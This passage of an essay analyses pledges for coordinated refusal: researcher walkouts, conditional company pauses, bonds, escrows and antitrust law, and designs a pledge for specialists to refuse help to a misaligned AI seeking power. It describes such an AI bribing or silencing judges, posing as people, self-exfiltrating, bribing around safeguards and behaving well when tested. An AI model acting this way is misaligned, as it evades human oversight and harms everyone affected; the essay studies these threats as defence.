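The organisers would collect real names but keep them secret unless the pledge took effect. Meanwhile, they would publish a tally for each company under a code name, such as 27 signers at company A and 98 at company B. Researchers could see the walkout approaching and prepare for it. Even if the pledge never took effect, the public could see how many people were willing to risk something. An outsider might still guess which company was which from the size of its tally.

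It is harder to check that signers work where they say they do. Without a check, anyone could inflate the tally, including a company that wanted its rivals' researchers to stop. The obvious method is to send a message to a work email address, but the employer might see it, and the author doubts that any method is free of risk. The author wants to start with a survey of which version of the pledge people would sign, but the survey has the same problem.

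The author would also let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and expects them to do so if they leave the company. This is reasonable, but it makes the tally less informative. Someone who signed when the walkout looked remote may reconsider when it is one signature away. The organisers could prevent a wave of late withdrawals by letting only people who had changed jobs withdraw once every company was close to its threshold.

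Researchers have good reasons not to sign. Their employers could fire them, and some couldn't afford several months without pay. According to an estimate in the proposal, about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States studied abroad. Many now have citizenship or permanent residence, but those on visas such as the H-1B would have 60 days after losing their job to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also come under government scrutiny.

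A job offer can remove much of this risk. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they weren't facing months without pay. The letter had no threshold, and it doesn't show how many would have left, because Altman was back within days. A rival company couldn't support a walkout meant to stop the researchers' work in this way, since it would be hiring them to continue it. A charity or a government could pay them to do something else.

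The November 2026 essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a smaller agreement. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, and tell worried staff that Anthropic will build one if OpenAI doesn't. The staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to prevent that. If so, both groups could refuse to build it. This is in effect an assurance contract between two groups, which is much easier to arrange than one among seven. The essay concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model.

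American law protects workers from dismissal if they strike together over working conditions, but not if they strike over something else. The essay relies less on this protection than on top researchers being very hard to replace. It warns that AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as 2027, so anyone who wants to organise a walkout may not have long.

Some people think researchers should stop work without waiting for others. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* defends such resignations against the writer Scott Alexander, who worries that stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely if the race continues anyway. A conditional walkout should worry him less, because nobody would leave until enough people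 at rival companies had agreed to leave too. But Coxon could resign without anyone else's agreement, and his resignation prompted staff at four companies to discuss what to do.

### Pausing if every rival pauses

In July, Stop the AI Race made a similar demand of the companies themselves. It called on the chief executive of every major company to commit publicly to pausing work on the most advanced models if every other major company credibly did the same. Sloan joined the march because he was impressed that a protest had a clear, achievable objective.

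Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks losing to its rivals. This leaves open whether companies would free ride by continuing while the others paused, or face only an assurance problem, in which each would pause if it knew the others would too. A conditional promise to pause could work if they face only an assurance problem, but free riders would make the promise and then break it.

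The chief executives' replies suggest an assurance problem, though they risk little by sounding willing. According to Stop The AI Race, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the Davos meeting in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race, but other companies are also competing. In September, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, The Irish Times reported.

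The most detailed reply is a statement by the Anthropic Institute, which Sloan quotes. It says Anthropic "expects" it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and there were systems for checking that they had. Michaël Trazzi, who organises the marches, objects that expecting to do something isn't the same as committing to it.

Even a firm commitment in these words might never take effect. If two companies each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promise without either ever pausing. A threshold pledge avoids this because it takes effect when enough parties have signed, before any of them has to pause. If the companies agreed to pause seven days after the last of them had signed, none would have to go first. They would also need a list of the companies that had to sign, because "every other major lab" could include one that nobody had heard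 of when the promise was made.

Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work as soon as they hear about the failure. They resume only after dealing with the danger. This isn't a threshold pledge, because a failed test triggers the pause rather than a number of signers, but it does give developers a shared signal for when to pause.

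Stop the AI Race later changed its demands. In September its marchers called for a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place, and urged employees to leave OpenAI and Anthropic. In November they called for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. Such a treaty would need only two signatures, and each government could force its own companies to comply.

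### What the companies and their staff signed

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company that pauses alone is in much the same position as a specialist who refuses alone, so it isn't surprising that Anthropic wanted a condition. But this condition does little for coordination, because two closely matched companies can each cite the other as a reason to keep going. If each instead promised to pause if the other agreed to, they would have a way to stop.

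In July, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. It had 1,171 signers on 29 July and 1,224 soon afterwards, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers made no promises themselves, and as The Decoder points out, the statement calls only for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

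Signing the statement was also fairly safe. Amodei signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped with the wording. The total is therefore weak evidence of how many researchers would join a walkout that their managers opposed.

The statement may still help with the assurance problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who thought she was alone in worrying can now see over a thousand names, and an organiser of a walkout would know whom to approach first.

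In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that democratic governments and industry work together to control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match that commitment.

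Anthropic's commitment was unconditional, so it wasn't a threshold pledge. One rival decided to follow its example, probably because a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind. A company that slows down doesn't have that assurance, and two people with knowledge of the matter told The Irish Times that companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei had compared Anthropic's evaluators to bank regulators. Karpf replies in his newsletter that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Critics have since complained that the evaluators have less access than employees do. The essay on unions suggests that organised staff could hold companies to these promises by setting a deadline and protesting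 if the companies missed it.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the companies signed together, none had to go first, which is one effect of a threshold. But each company still has to guess whether the others will comply.

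### Asking for a law

By 30 November, Amodei was asking the government to impose rules on companies like his. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the law he outlined would let the government block models that failed safety tests and would set safety standards that companies had to meet before going further. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

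Anthropic adopted a similar wait on its own, but only for 14 days, and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as Anthropic will wait alone. Part of that difference may be a negotiating position, but it suggests that fear of falling behind strongly affects what a company will do voluntarily. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have minded the 14-day wait.

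A law would bind the hold-outs too, so it wouldn't need a threshold, but it would still need a government willing to use it. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says Anthropic quietly circulated a draft bill that would make it very hard to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The government would have to prove an imminent risk to a single federal court and show that nothing milder would work, and any order would expire after 45 days.

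Amodei still opposes a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A universal pause would address only the first objection. If the other two matter much to him, he might not sign a conditional pause even if every rival already had, because he wouldn't want the pause itself.

All of these commitments are about how people build AI, and none is a promise to refuse help to a misaligned AI that is trying to take power. The researchers' walkout is the most similar, because the people who could sign it have skills that such an AI might need. Unlike the ten specialists, though, these researchers face nothing worse than dismissal by their employer, and they could go back to work after a few months.

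## What would a pledge to refuse a misaligned AI have to say?

A pledge to refuse a misaligned AI would have to specify who signs it, what triggers the refusal, which kinds of help it forbids, how long it lasts and who can see the signers' names. The trigger is probably the hardest to specify, because somebody has to decide whether the AI is misaligned, perhaps on evidence that the signers can't see.

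So far, the ten specialists have known that the AI is bidding for control. Real signers would do better to organise before any AI made such a bid, while they could still meet safely. Besides a threshold, their pledge would then need a trigger, a later event that obliges them to start refusing. A pledge for the ten specialists might read like this (it is an invented illustration, not a legal text):

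> 1. *Signers.* This pledge is open to the ten people with the access listed below. It takes effect if at least nine of them sign by 30 June.
> 2. *Trigger.* I will start refusing when three of the five judges named below declare that the AI is trying to take control without authority.
> 3. *Forbidden help.* I will not knowingly give the AI, or anyone acting for it, work, access, money or information.
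> 4. *Duration.* I will keep refusing until three of the judges withdraw the declaration.
> 5. *Secrecy.* An escrow agent will keep my name secret unless the pledge takes effect, and will then give it only to the other signers.

Seven refusals are enough to stop the AI, so if nine people sign, two can break their word without changing the result.

### Whose refusal would matter?

A refusal matters only if the AI can't easily get the same help from somebody else. RentAHuman has so many people offering to run errands that a pledge among them would be hopeless. The table gives rough guesses for three groups whose members would be harder to replace.

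| Signers | What they could withhold | Who could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators | Power, repairs, entry to the building | Few people at one site, but the AI might move to another |
| Engineers at an AI company | Permissions, approval of changes to the system | Few colleagues with the same permissions, but the AI may learn to do the work |
| Officials | Permits, legal orders, police protection | Often a deputy or a successor |

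If the AI needs help from all three groups, only one of them has to hold out. If each group has a 48 per cent chance of holding out, independently of the others, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will. The proposed researchers' walkout, by contrast, fails if any one of the companies falls short. Organisers should therefore draw up a separate pledge for each group, so that a shortfall among officials doesn't release the engineers. In practice the groups wouldn't be fully independent, because news that the engineers had given in might persuade the data-centre operators to do the same.

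If N people in a group could help the AI and it needs H of them, at least N − H + 1 must refuse. For example, if the AI needs four of ten specialists, at least seven must refuse. That number rises by one each time the AI finds a helper outside the group or learns to manage with one fewer.

| Helpers the AI needs | Refusals needed | Chance of that many if each of the ten refuses with probability 0.9 |
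|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 99% |
| 3 | 8 | 93% |
| 2 | 9 | 74% |
| 1 | 10 | 35% |

Refusing can't stop an AI that needs no human help. The sample pledge would become useless even before that. Once a single helper was enough, the AI could win with the help of the tenth person, who never signed, even if the nine signers kept their word. Organisers would therefore have to review the threshold every few months and, if necessary, ask people to sign again.

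Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to Anthropic, its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic also says that Claude doesn't yet work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

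Anthropic estimated the 26 per cent itself from internal records such as Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks. The figure covers only research and development, so it is little evidence of whether an AI could manage without electricians. People still supervise that quarter of the work, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

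One person may be able to supervise a lot of it, though. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if the true figure were 4, one willing engineer could do the work of four, and the AI might not need anyone else's help.

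For now, some of the work still depends on people. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude was writing code faster than people could check it. But a pledge should start with the people whose help a misaligned AI would need even if it were willing to break every rule. Human review is a company rule that such an AI would have no reason to follow, so reviewers would be among those people only if the computers were physically unable to run code that nobody had approved.

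### Who decides that the AI is misaligned?

The company that built an AI knows most about it but could lose a lot of money by declaring it dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* suggests that developers, outside organisations or a mixture of the two could test models for dangerous capabilities. Developers could also check each other's models, but the paper cites a survey that found little support for this.

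The experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is fairly encouraging about using outsiders as judges. METR spent about 11 weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the outside evaluators the company has promised to admit would also report incidents, so they would be natural judges for a pledge.

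They might be too slow, however. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. (This threshold concerned AI automating research, not misalignment.) METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If four of the ten specialists helped the AI during a delay that long, the remaining six would be too few to stop it.

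The signers would also have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. Much of it could also be interpreted in several ways. A specialist who insisted on seeing the proof herself might never start refusing, so clause 2 commits her to accept the judges' decision.

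That makes the judges a target. If the AI has a 10 per cent chance of bribing or silencing each judge, independently of the others, it has a 10 per cent chance of preventing a declaration when there is only one judge. With five judges, it has to stop three, and its chance falls to about 1 per cent.

The judges need to know what counts as evidence. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a particular ability. It explains that a model may fail a test for such an ability when a better prompt would have let it pass, or pass because it has memorised similar tasks. Testing for misalignment is even harder, because a capable AI could behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

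It is easier to judge what an AI has already done, such as copying itself to computers outside the company or offering people money to get round a safeguard. But the pledge has to name a narrow list of acts. In August, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions, and Mint reports that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. If any blocked decision could trigger the pledge, the specialists would never get any work done. A second system reviews what agents have already done and sends about 50 of its most serious cases to people each week, which is a more manageable number for the judges.

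How sure should the judges be? Suppose the specialists receive an offer from an AI that may or may not be misaligned. If it is, they are better off by 800 in total if they all refuse than if they all help (1,000 against 200). If the offer is innocent, refusing costs them ten payments of 20, which is 200. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is misaligned. They should refuse if

800*p* > 200(1 − *p*),

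which means if *p* is above one in five. If a false alarm would also disrupt a hospital that relied on the AI, and cost 3,200 in all, they should refuse only if *p* is above four in five.

This calculation treats each alarm separately. If the judges sound the alarm whenever the chance reaches one in five, many of their alarms will be false, and signers may start to ignore them. *Coordinated Pausing* has the same difficulty with its own trigger. It argues for a very high threshold because a pause is disruptive, but it also stresses that not missing a dangerous model is crucial, and it doesn't settle how to balance the two.

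The pledge could partly address this with two levels of alarm. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends leaving a buffer, so that safeguards start when tests suggest a dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. Similarly, any two judges could ask the specialists to avoid irreversible actions, such as handing over passwords, for a week. Three judges could then order a full refusal if the evidence got stronger. A false alarm at the lower level would cause only a week's delay.

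### Help that people don't know they are giving

Clause 3 forbids only knowing help, so an AI could get round it by pretending to be a person. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, AI agents used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. If the maintainer had believed them and agreed, they wouldn't have broken a pledge like the specialists'.

Deception could defeat the pledge even if everyone is sincere. Suppose all ten specialists sign and would never knowingly help the AI, but it has an independent 30 per cent chance of fooling each of them. If stopping the AI takes at least seven refusals, the pledge will work only 65 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the AI will get the help it needs even though no one has broken their promise.

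Deleting the word "knowingly" would make the pledge worse. A specialist who unwittingly answered an AI's email would have broken her word, so nobody could sign with confidence. She might also stop doing her ordinary job, since almost any request could come from an AI.

A better pledge would name a few sensitive acts and require a check before each one. For example, a signer might promise not to give anyone new access, approve a change to the AI's safeguards or move its files until she had confirmed the request face to face with a colleague she knew. She wouldn't have to work out whether she was dealing with an AI, because the rule would apply to every request, whoever made it. The rule would also cover a person the AI had hired, and a signer who suspected the truth would find it harder to avoid asking.

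The checks would slow down honest work, so the list should be short. The specialists should start the checks as soon as the pledge takes effect, because an AI that uses false identities will probably do so before anyone has declared it misaligned.

The words "work, access, money or information" also cover acts that most people would not want the pledge to forbid. If the AI already controlled the electricity supply, paying an electricity bill would give it money. A doctor who treated one of its helpers might be doing work for it. A signer who has to break an unreasonable rule in the first week may take the others less seriously. A list of sensitive acts avoids this problem too.

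### Refusing every day

A specialist has to refuse again each day, so even a small daily risk of giving in adds up. Suppose all ten specialists sign, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving in on any given day, and anyone who gives in stays with the AI. The chance that at least seven are still refusing is 99 per cent after 100 days, but only 63 per cent after a year.

The other signatories may not notice when someone gives in. A payment leaves a record, but a specialist could secretly give the AI a password and go on refusing in public. A daily message confirming that she was still refusing would not prove it, because she could lie.

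The specialists could make secret breaches harder by requiring two of them for any sensitive act. A defector could then do little alone and would have to risk sounding out a colleague. They could also give up their access when the judges declared the AI misaligned, and each could check that the others had. But they might need that access to shut the AI down, and their employer might give it to somebody more willing.

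Clause 4 has no end date, which is a lot to ask of a signer who can't know how long the struggle will last. The pledge could instead run for 90 days and continue only if nine people renewed it. More people might sign on those terms, but each renewal would recreate the original assurance problem on a date the AI could prepare for.

A signer also needs to know when she can give up. The judges could release everyone once they had confirmed that fewer than seven people were still refusing. They should require good evidence, because otherwise the AI could end the refusal by spreading a rumour. But they may not have it, since the breaches are secret.

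### Who can see the names?

The first person to sign takes the greatest risk, because the AI could single her out while she has no allies. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) discusses a similar problem among victims of sexual harassment. A lone accuser may face retaliation or disbelief, so many victims who would support somebody else's complaint are unwilling to make the first one.

Their solution is for each victim to deposit her complaint with a trusted third party, who keeps it secret until a stated number of people have complained about the same person, then sends all the complaints to the authorities together. A victim doesn't know whether others have already made deposits, but she knows she won't have to come forward first or alone. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, later put this into practice by releasing a name only when another person's report matches.

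Clause 5 would protect the specialists in the same way. If only four sign by 30 June, the escrow agent destroys the list, and the AI never learns who signed unless it has already obtained the list. Keeping the names on paper in a safe would help, since an AI that broke into a computer where they were stored could find them all at once.

An escrow doesn't guarantee enough matches. When Nebraska let people in civil lawsuits deposit settlement offers in this way, they made 252 offers and settled one case. Ayres and Unkovic also simulated harassment complaints at a university, using figures they assumed after informally asking professors and students. The escrow raised the chance that a harasser would face investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent, but about three-quarters of the deposited complaints were never released. When a release needed three complaints instead of two, that share rose to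 97 per cent. The specialists need nine signatures, but they have the advantage of knowing who the other nine people are.

The escrow can also do harm by hiding people who would have spoken up anyway. When Ayres and Unkovic assumed that 70 per cent of victims would complain openly without an escrow, introducing one slightly reduced the chance of an investigation. They would therefore let victims complain openly even after making a deposit. A specialist who isn't afraid of the AI should likewise be free to publish her name, because other specialists may find one visible signature more reassuring than several hidden ones.

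Keeping the names secret would remove this reassurance. The escrow agent could publish a running tally without the names, but people would have to trust the count, and they couldn't tell whether it included the colleagues they most relied on or false signatures from the AI's supporters. The public would also learn little from a secret list. If the aim were partly to persuade a government to act, as it was for the scientists who boycotted missile-defence research, the signers would have to make their names public.

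An escrow could also help with the trigger. Any specialist the AI approached privately could deposit a report, and the escrow agent could pass the reports to the judges once there were three. Because no specialist would have seen the others' reports, similar details in all of them would be good evidence that the approaches were real. Ayres and Unkovic make the same point about victims who independently describe the same behaviour.

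The specialists also have to decide what happens to the list once the pledge takes effect. Under clause 5, all the signers receive it, so they know whom to watch and whom to support. But if nine people have the list and each has a 5 per cent chance of letting the AI see it, there is a 37 per cent chance that the AI will get it. If the escrow agent gave the names only to the judges, fewer people could leak them, but the signers would be less able to notice when one of them gave in.

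## What would enforce the refusal?

The sample pledge doesn't penalise a signer who breaks it. The simplest penalty would be a bond, a deposit that she loses if she helps the AI. A large enough bond would make refusing the better choice for each of the ten specialists, even if she expected all the others to give in. But the bond has to exceed what the AI offers by a good margin, and somebody has to take it from her before the AI wins. Much of the punishment from courts, reputation and criminal law comes after the outcome is known, so these are harder to rely on.

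### How large must the bond be?

With exactly seven signers and no penalty, refusing is the better bet for a signer only if P, the chance that the other six all keep their word, is above 5/13. This means the signer has to be about 85 per cent sure of each colleague.

Suppose each signer deposits a bond of d with a custodian, who keeps it if the signer helps the AI and returns it otherwise.

| How many of the other nine refuse | She refuses | She helps | Refusing is better if |
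|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more | 100 | 120 − d | d is above 20 |
| Exactly six | 100 | 20 − d | Always |
| Five or fewer | −30 | 20 − d | d is above 50 |

A bond above 20 stops free riding, because a signer who expects the refusal to succeed without her can no longer profit by taking the AI's money. A cascade is still possible with a bond of 40, because a signer who expects the refusal to collapse loses 30 by holding out and only 20 by helping. Above 50, refusing is better whatever her colleagues do, so a rumour about them no longer changes what she should do.

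A bond d between 20 and 50 still makes a cascade less likely. With exactly seven signers, a signer gets 130P − 30 on average if she refuses and 20 − d if she helps, so refusing is better if P is above (50 − d)/130. If the bond is 40, she needs to be only about 65 per cent sure that each colleague will refuse.

The 50 is the AI's payment of 20 plus the 30 that a refuser loses if the AI wins. If the AI offers b instead of 20, a signer who expects it to win gets −30 by refusing and b − d by accepting, so the bond d has to be above b + 30. But the signers fix the bond in advance, and the AI can raise its offer afterwards. If the bond is 60, the AI has to offer more than 60 to a signer who is confident that the others would stop it without her, but only more than 30 to one who expects the refusal to collapse. An AI could therefore halve what it has to pay by first frightening signers into expecting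 a collapse, and one with enough money could outbid any bond that ordinary people can afford.

A funder could put up larger bonds and give the money to those who kept their word. If all ten kept their word, bonds of 60 each would cost the funder 600, which is less than the 800 the ten would gain together by all refusing instead of all helping.

Suppose, however, that the custodian can collect the bond only if the refusers win, perhaps because it is a fine that a court will impose later. A bond above 20 still deters a free rider, because she expects to pay it. But in the bottom row the AI wins and nobody collects, so helping the AI brings 20 however large the bond is. With exactly seven signers, any breach makes the AI win, so nobody ever pays the bond. Each signer again has to be 85 per cent sure that each colleague will keep the pledge.

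The custodian must also return the deposits of people who keep the pledge, even if the AI wins. If the AI's victory wiped out everyone's deposit, the bond would deter nobody who expected that victory. Suppose a refuser has a 90 per cent chance of getting her deposit back after the AI wins, and a helper has a 20 per cent chance of keeping hers. Helping then adds only 70 per cent of the bond to her expected loss, so the bond has to be above 50/0.7, or about 71. To reduce the risk to refusers, the custodian could repay them as soon as the judges confirmed that fewer than seven were left.

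If money lost most of its value after the AI won, the bond and the AI's payment would both be worth less, but the punishment for refusing would be just as severe. If money kept a tenth of its value, the bond would have to be more than 20 + 30/0.1, or 320.

A smaller bond would be enough if the custodian shared the forfeited bonds among those who kept the pledge. Suppose all ten sign and four break the pledge. The other six each lose 30 but receive two-thirds of a bond. If d is the size of the bond, a signer who expects five others to refuse does better by refusing when −30 + 2d/3 is above 20 − d, which requires d above 30. With fewer refusers each share is larger, so a bond just above 30 is enough in every case. But nine signers who expected the refusal to fail could break the pledge together, leave the tenth to collect their bonds, and have her return the money. Giving the forfeited bonds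 to a charity would prevent this, but the bond would have to be above 50 again.

A bond may put some people off signing. Someone who means to keep her word may still fear that the custodian will wrongly accuse her, and if the chance of that is one in ten, a bond of 60 costs her 6 on average. Insincere signers who hope to collect a failure payment might still join, but they would lose their bonds if they then helped the AI.

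### What else could hold signers to their word?

A penalty that arrives late works like the late bond, so an enforcer must be able to act before the outcome is known, and the AI must not be able to stop the enforcer. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Enforcer | Can it act before the outcome is known? | How might the AI interfere? |
|---|---|---|
| Bond | Yes, if someone reports the breach | Pay more than the bond, or corrupt the custodian |
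| Damages from a court | Rarely | Win before the case ends |
| Court order to stop | Possibly within days | Keep the breach secret |
| Automatic contract | Within minutes of a report | Fake or block the report, or exploit a flaw in the program |
| Reputation | Partly | Reward helpers, or accuse loyal signers |
| Loss of access | Yes | Use the access before anyone notices |
| Criminal law | An arrest can, but a trial probably can't | Threaten or bribe officials |

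### How lenders resist separate deals

Lenders to struggling companies already promise each other not to make separate deals. SIFMA's *Memorandum of Amici Curiae* (2026), a court brief by trade groups that represent lenders, explains why. Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million but is now worth only $50 million. It offers the lenders who hold 51 per cent of the debt a chance to swap their loans for $50 million of new debt that ranks ahead of everyone else's. Without the swap, they could expect to recover about $25.5 million, but the swap gives them a claim on the company's full value and leaves the other lenders with nothing.

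A lender who expects the swap to go ahead should therefore join it, even if she would rather everyone refused. In one such deal, by the mattress maker Serta Simmons, lenders who took part stood to recover 79.5 per cent of their claims, while the other lenders stood to recover 1.5 per cent. SIFMA's brief cites a count of 8 coercive deals in 2022 and 49 in 2024.

Lenders responded with cooperation agreements. Each signer promises not to negotiate or deal with the borrower unless a stated share of the group supports the deal. The agreements also restrict sales of the debt, because a lender could otherwise escape the promise by selling to someone who hadn't made it. A refusal pledge needs a similar rule, or a specialist could resign and pass her access to a successor who hadn't signed.

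The cable company Altice USA had about $26 billion of debt when its lenders signed a cooperation agreement. In November 2025, the company renamed itself Optimum and sued the lenders, accusing them of breaking antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Cadwalader's *Cooperation Agreements Under Fire* (2026) describes Optimum's complaint that no lender could restructure the company's debt unless two-thirds of the group approved. According to Mondaq's *Optimum's Shot Across The Bow*, Optimum alleges that the group held 99 per cent of its outstanding debt.

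The lenders seem to have got most of what they wanted without a ruling. In October 2026 ECO's *Antiga Altice USA prepara ‘falência’ para reestruturar dívida de 26 mil milhões* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Optimum was preparing a bankruptcy filing that would give its lenders most of the company. A month later Optimum asked the court for a 30-day pause to negotiate a settlement (Geoghegan, 2026, *Optimum Eyes Deal In Apollo, BlackRock Debt Antitrust Suit*).

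So a large group apparently held together for about two years against a borrower that wanted to divide it. But Octus, which covers corporate debt, says it is untested whether these agreements can be enforced, so the lenders may not have stayed together out of fear of a court. Big lenders expect to meet again in the next restructuring, where a firm that broke the agreement might be left out, but the specialists can't count on having a later chance to exclude a defector.

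### What a court could do

The specialists' pledge could probably be a binding contract, since each signer makes her promise in return for the others'. If one of them broke it, the rest could sue her for damages. But a lawsuit can take years, and the courts might no longer exist if the AI won in the meantime.

A court can also order someone to stop, and a promise not to help is well suited to this. In 1852 Johanna Wagner, a singer who had promised to perform at one London theatre and nowhere else, accepted a better offer from a rival. An English court wouldn't force her to sing, but it forbade her to sing for the rival. The theatre's manager also sued the rival for luring her away, and the judges accepted that such a claim was possible. A judge today can issue a temporary order within days, and can fine or jail anyone who disobeys it. The other signers would first have to find out about the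 breach. They could also sue a person or company acting for the AI, but only one within the court's reach.

Courts are less willing to enforce bonds. An American court will usually enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. If exactly seven people sign and one breaks the pledge, the payoff to each of the other six falls from 100 to −30, a total loss of 780. A bond of 60 is small compared with that loss. But if ten sign, one breach does no damage by itself, so a signer who lost her deposit might argue that the forfeiture was a penalty.

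Many AI companies are based in California, where a contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession is generally void. Helping an AI to seize power would hardly count as a lawful profession, but working with a harmless AI might, even if the judges had wrongly declared it misaligned.

### When refusing together is illegal

A court could also decide that the refusal itself broke the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, are illegal whatever their purpose. For most others, courts weigh their effect on competition. Anyone suing under that test has to define a market and show anticompetitive conduct, net harm to competition and an injury of the kind the law is meant to prevent, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Why Lender Co-Op Agreements Should Withstand US Antitrust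 Scrutiny* explains.

A group boycott, which is a joint refusal to deal with someone, can fall under either rule. Cadwalader notes that courts may condemn one automatically if competitors agree on it, but that the Supreme Court is reluctant to do so when the economic effects aren't obvious.

Optimum's lenders can cite two appeals-court decisions, from 1982 and 2005, that allowed creditors to act together to collect existing debts. Those decisions wouldn't help the specialists much, because the specialists have no debt to collect and would be turning down new business. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled on an agreement that did concern new business, in which beer wholesalers had agreed not to sell to shops on credit, and found it automatically illegal.

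The National Law Review's *The Antitrust Attack on Co-op Agreements Is a Stunt* sides with the lenders and expects Optimum's argument to fail, but warns that courts are more likely to object to clauses that penalise members for dealing separately with the borrower than to a promise to share information and negotiate together. A bond is such a penalty, so it is the easiest part of the pledge to challenge in court, even though it does the most to deter members from defecting.

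A concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. Citing this case, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and that a safety argument would probably not save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production. A plan to invest jointly in safety research, while each company set its own timetable, would look very different to a court.

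Other lawyers disagree about how serious the problem is. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced shared safety procedures and let the delay follow from those.

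A court may have to settle this. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object only to an agreement among rivals, not to any company slowing down on its own. As evidence they cite the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay, and even the employees' July statement, which asked the government to act. Koenig's *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (2026) reports that in late October the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could split off its part of the case and arbitrate it.

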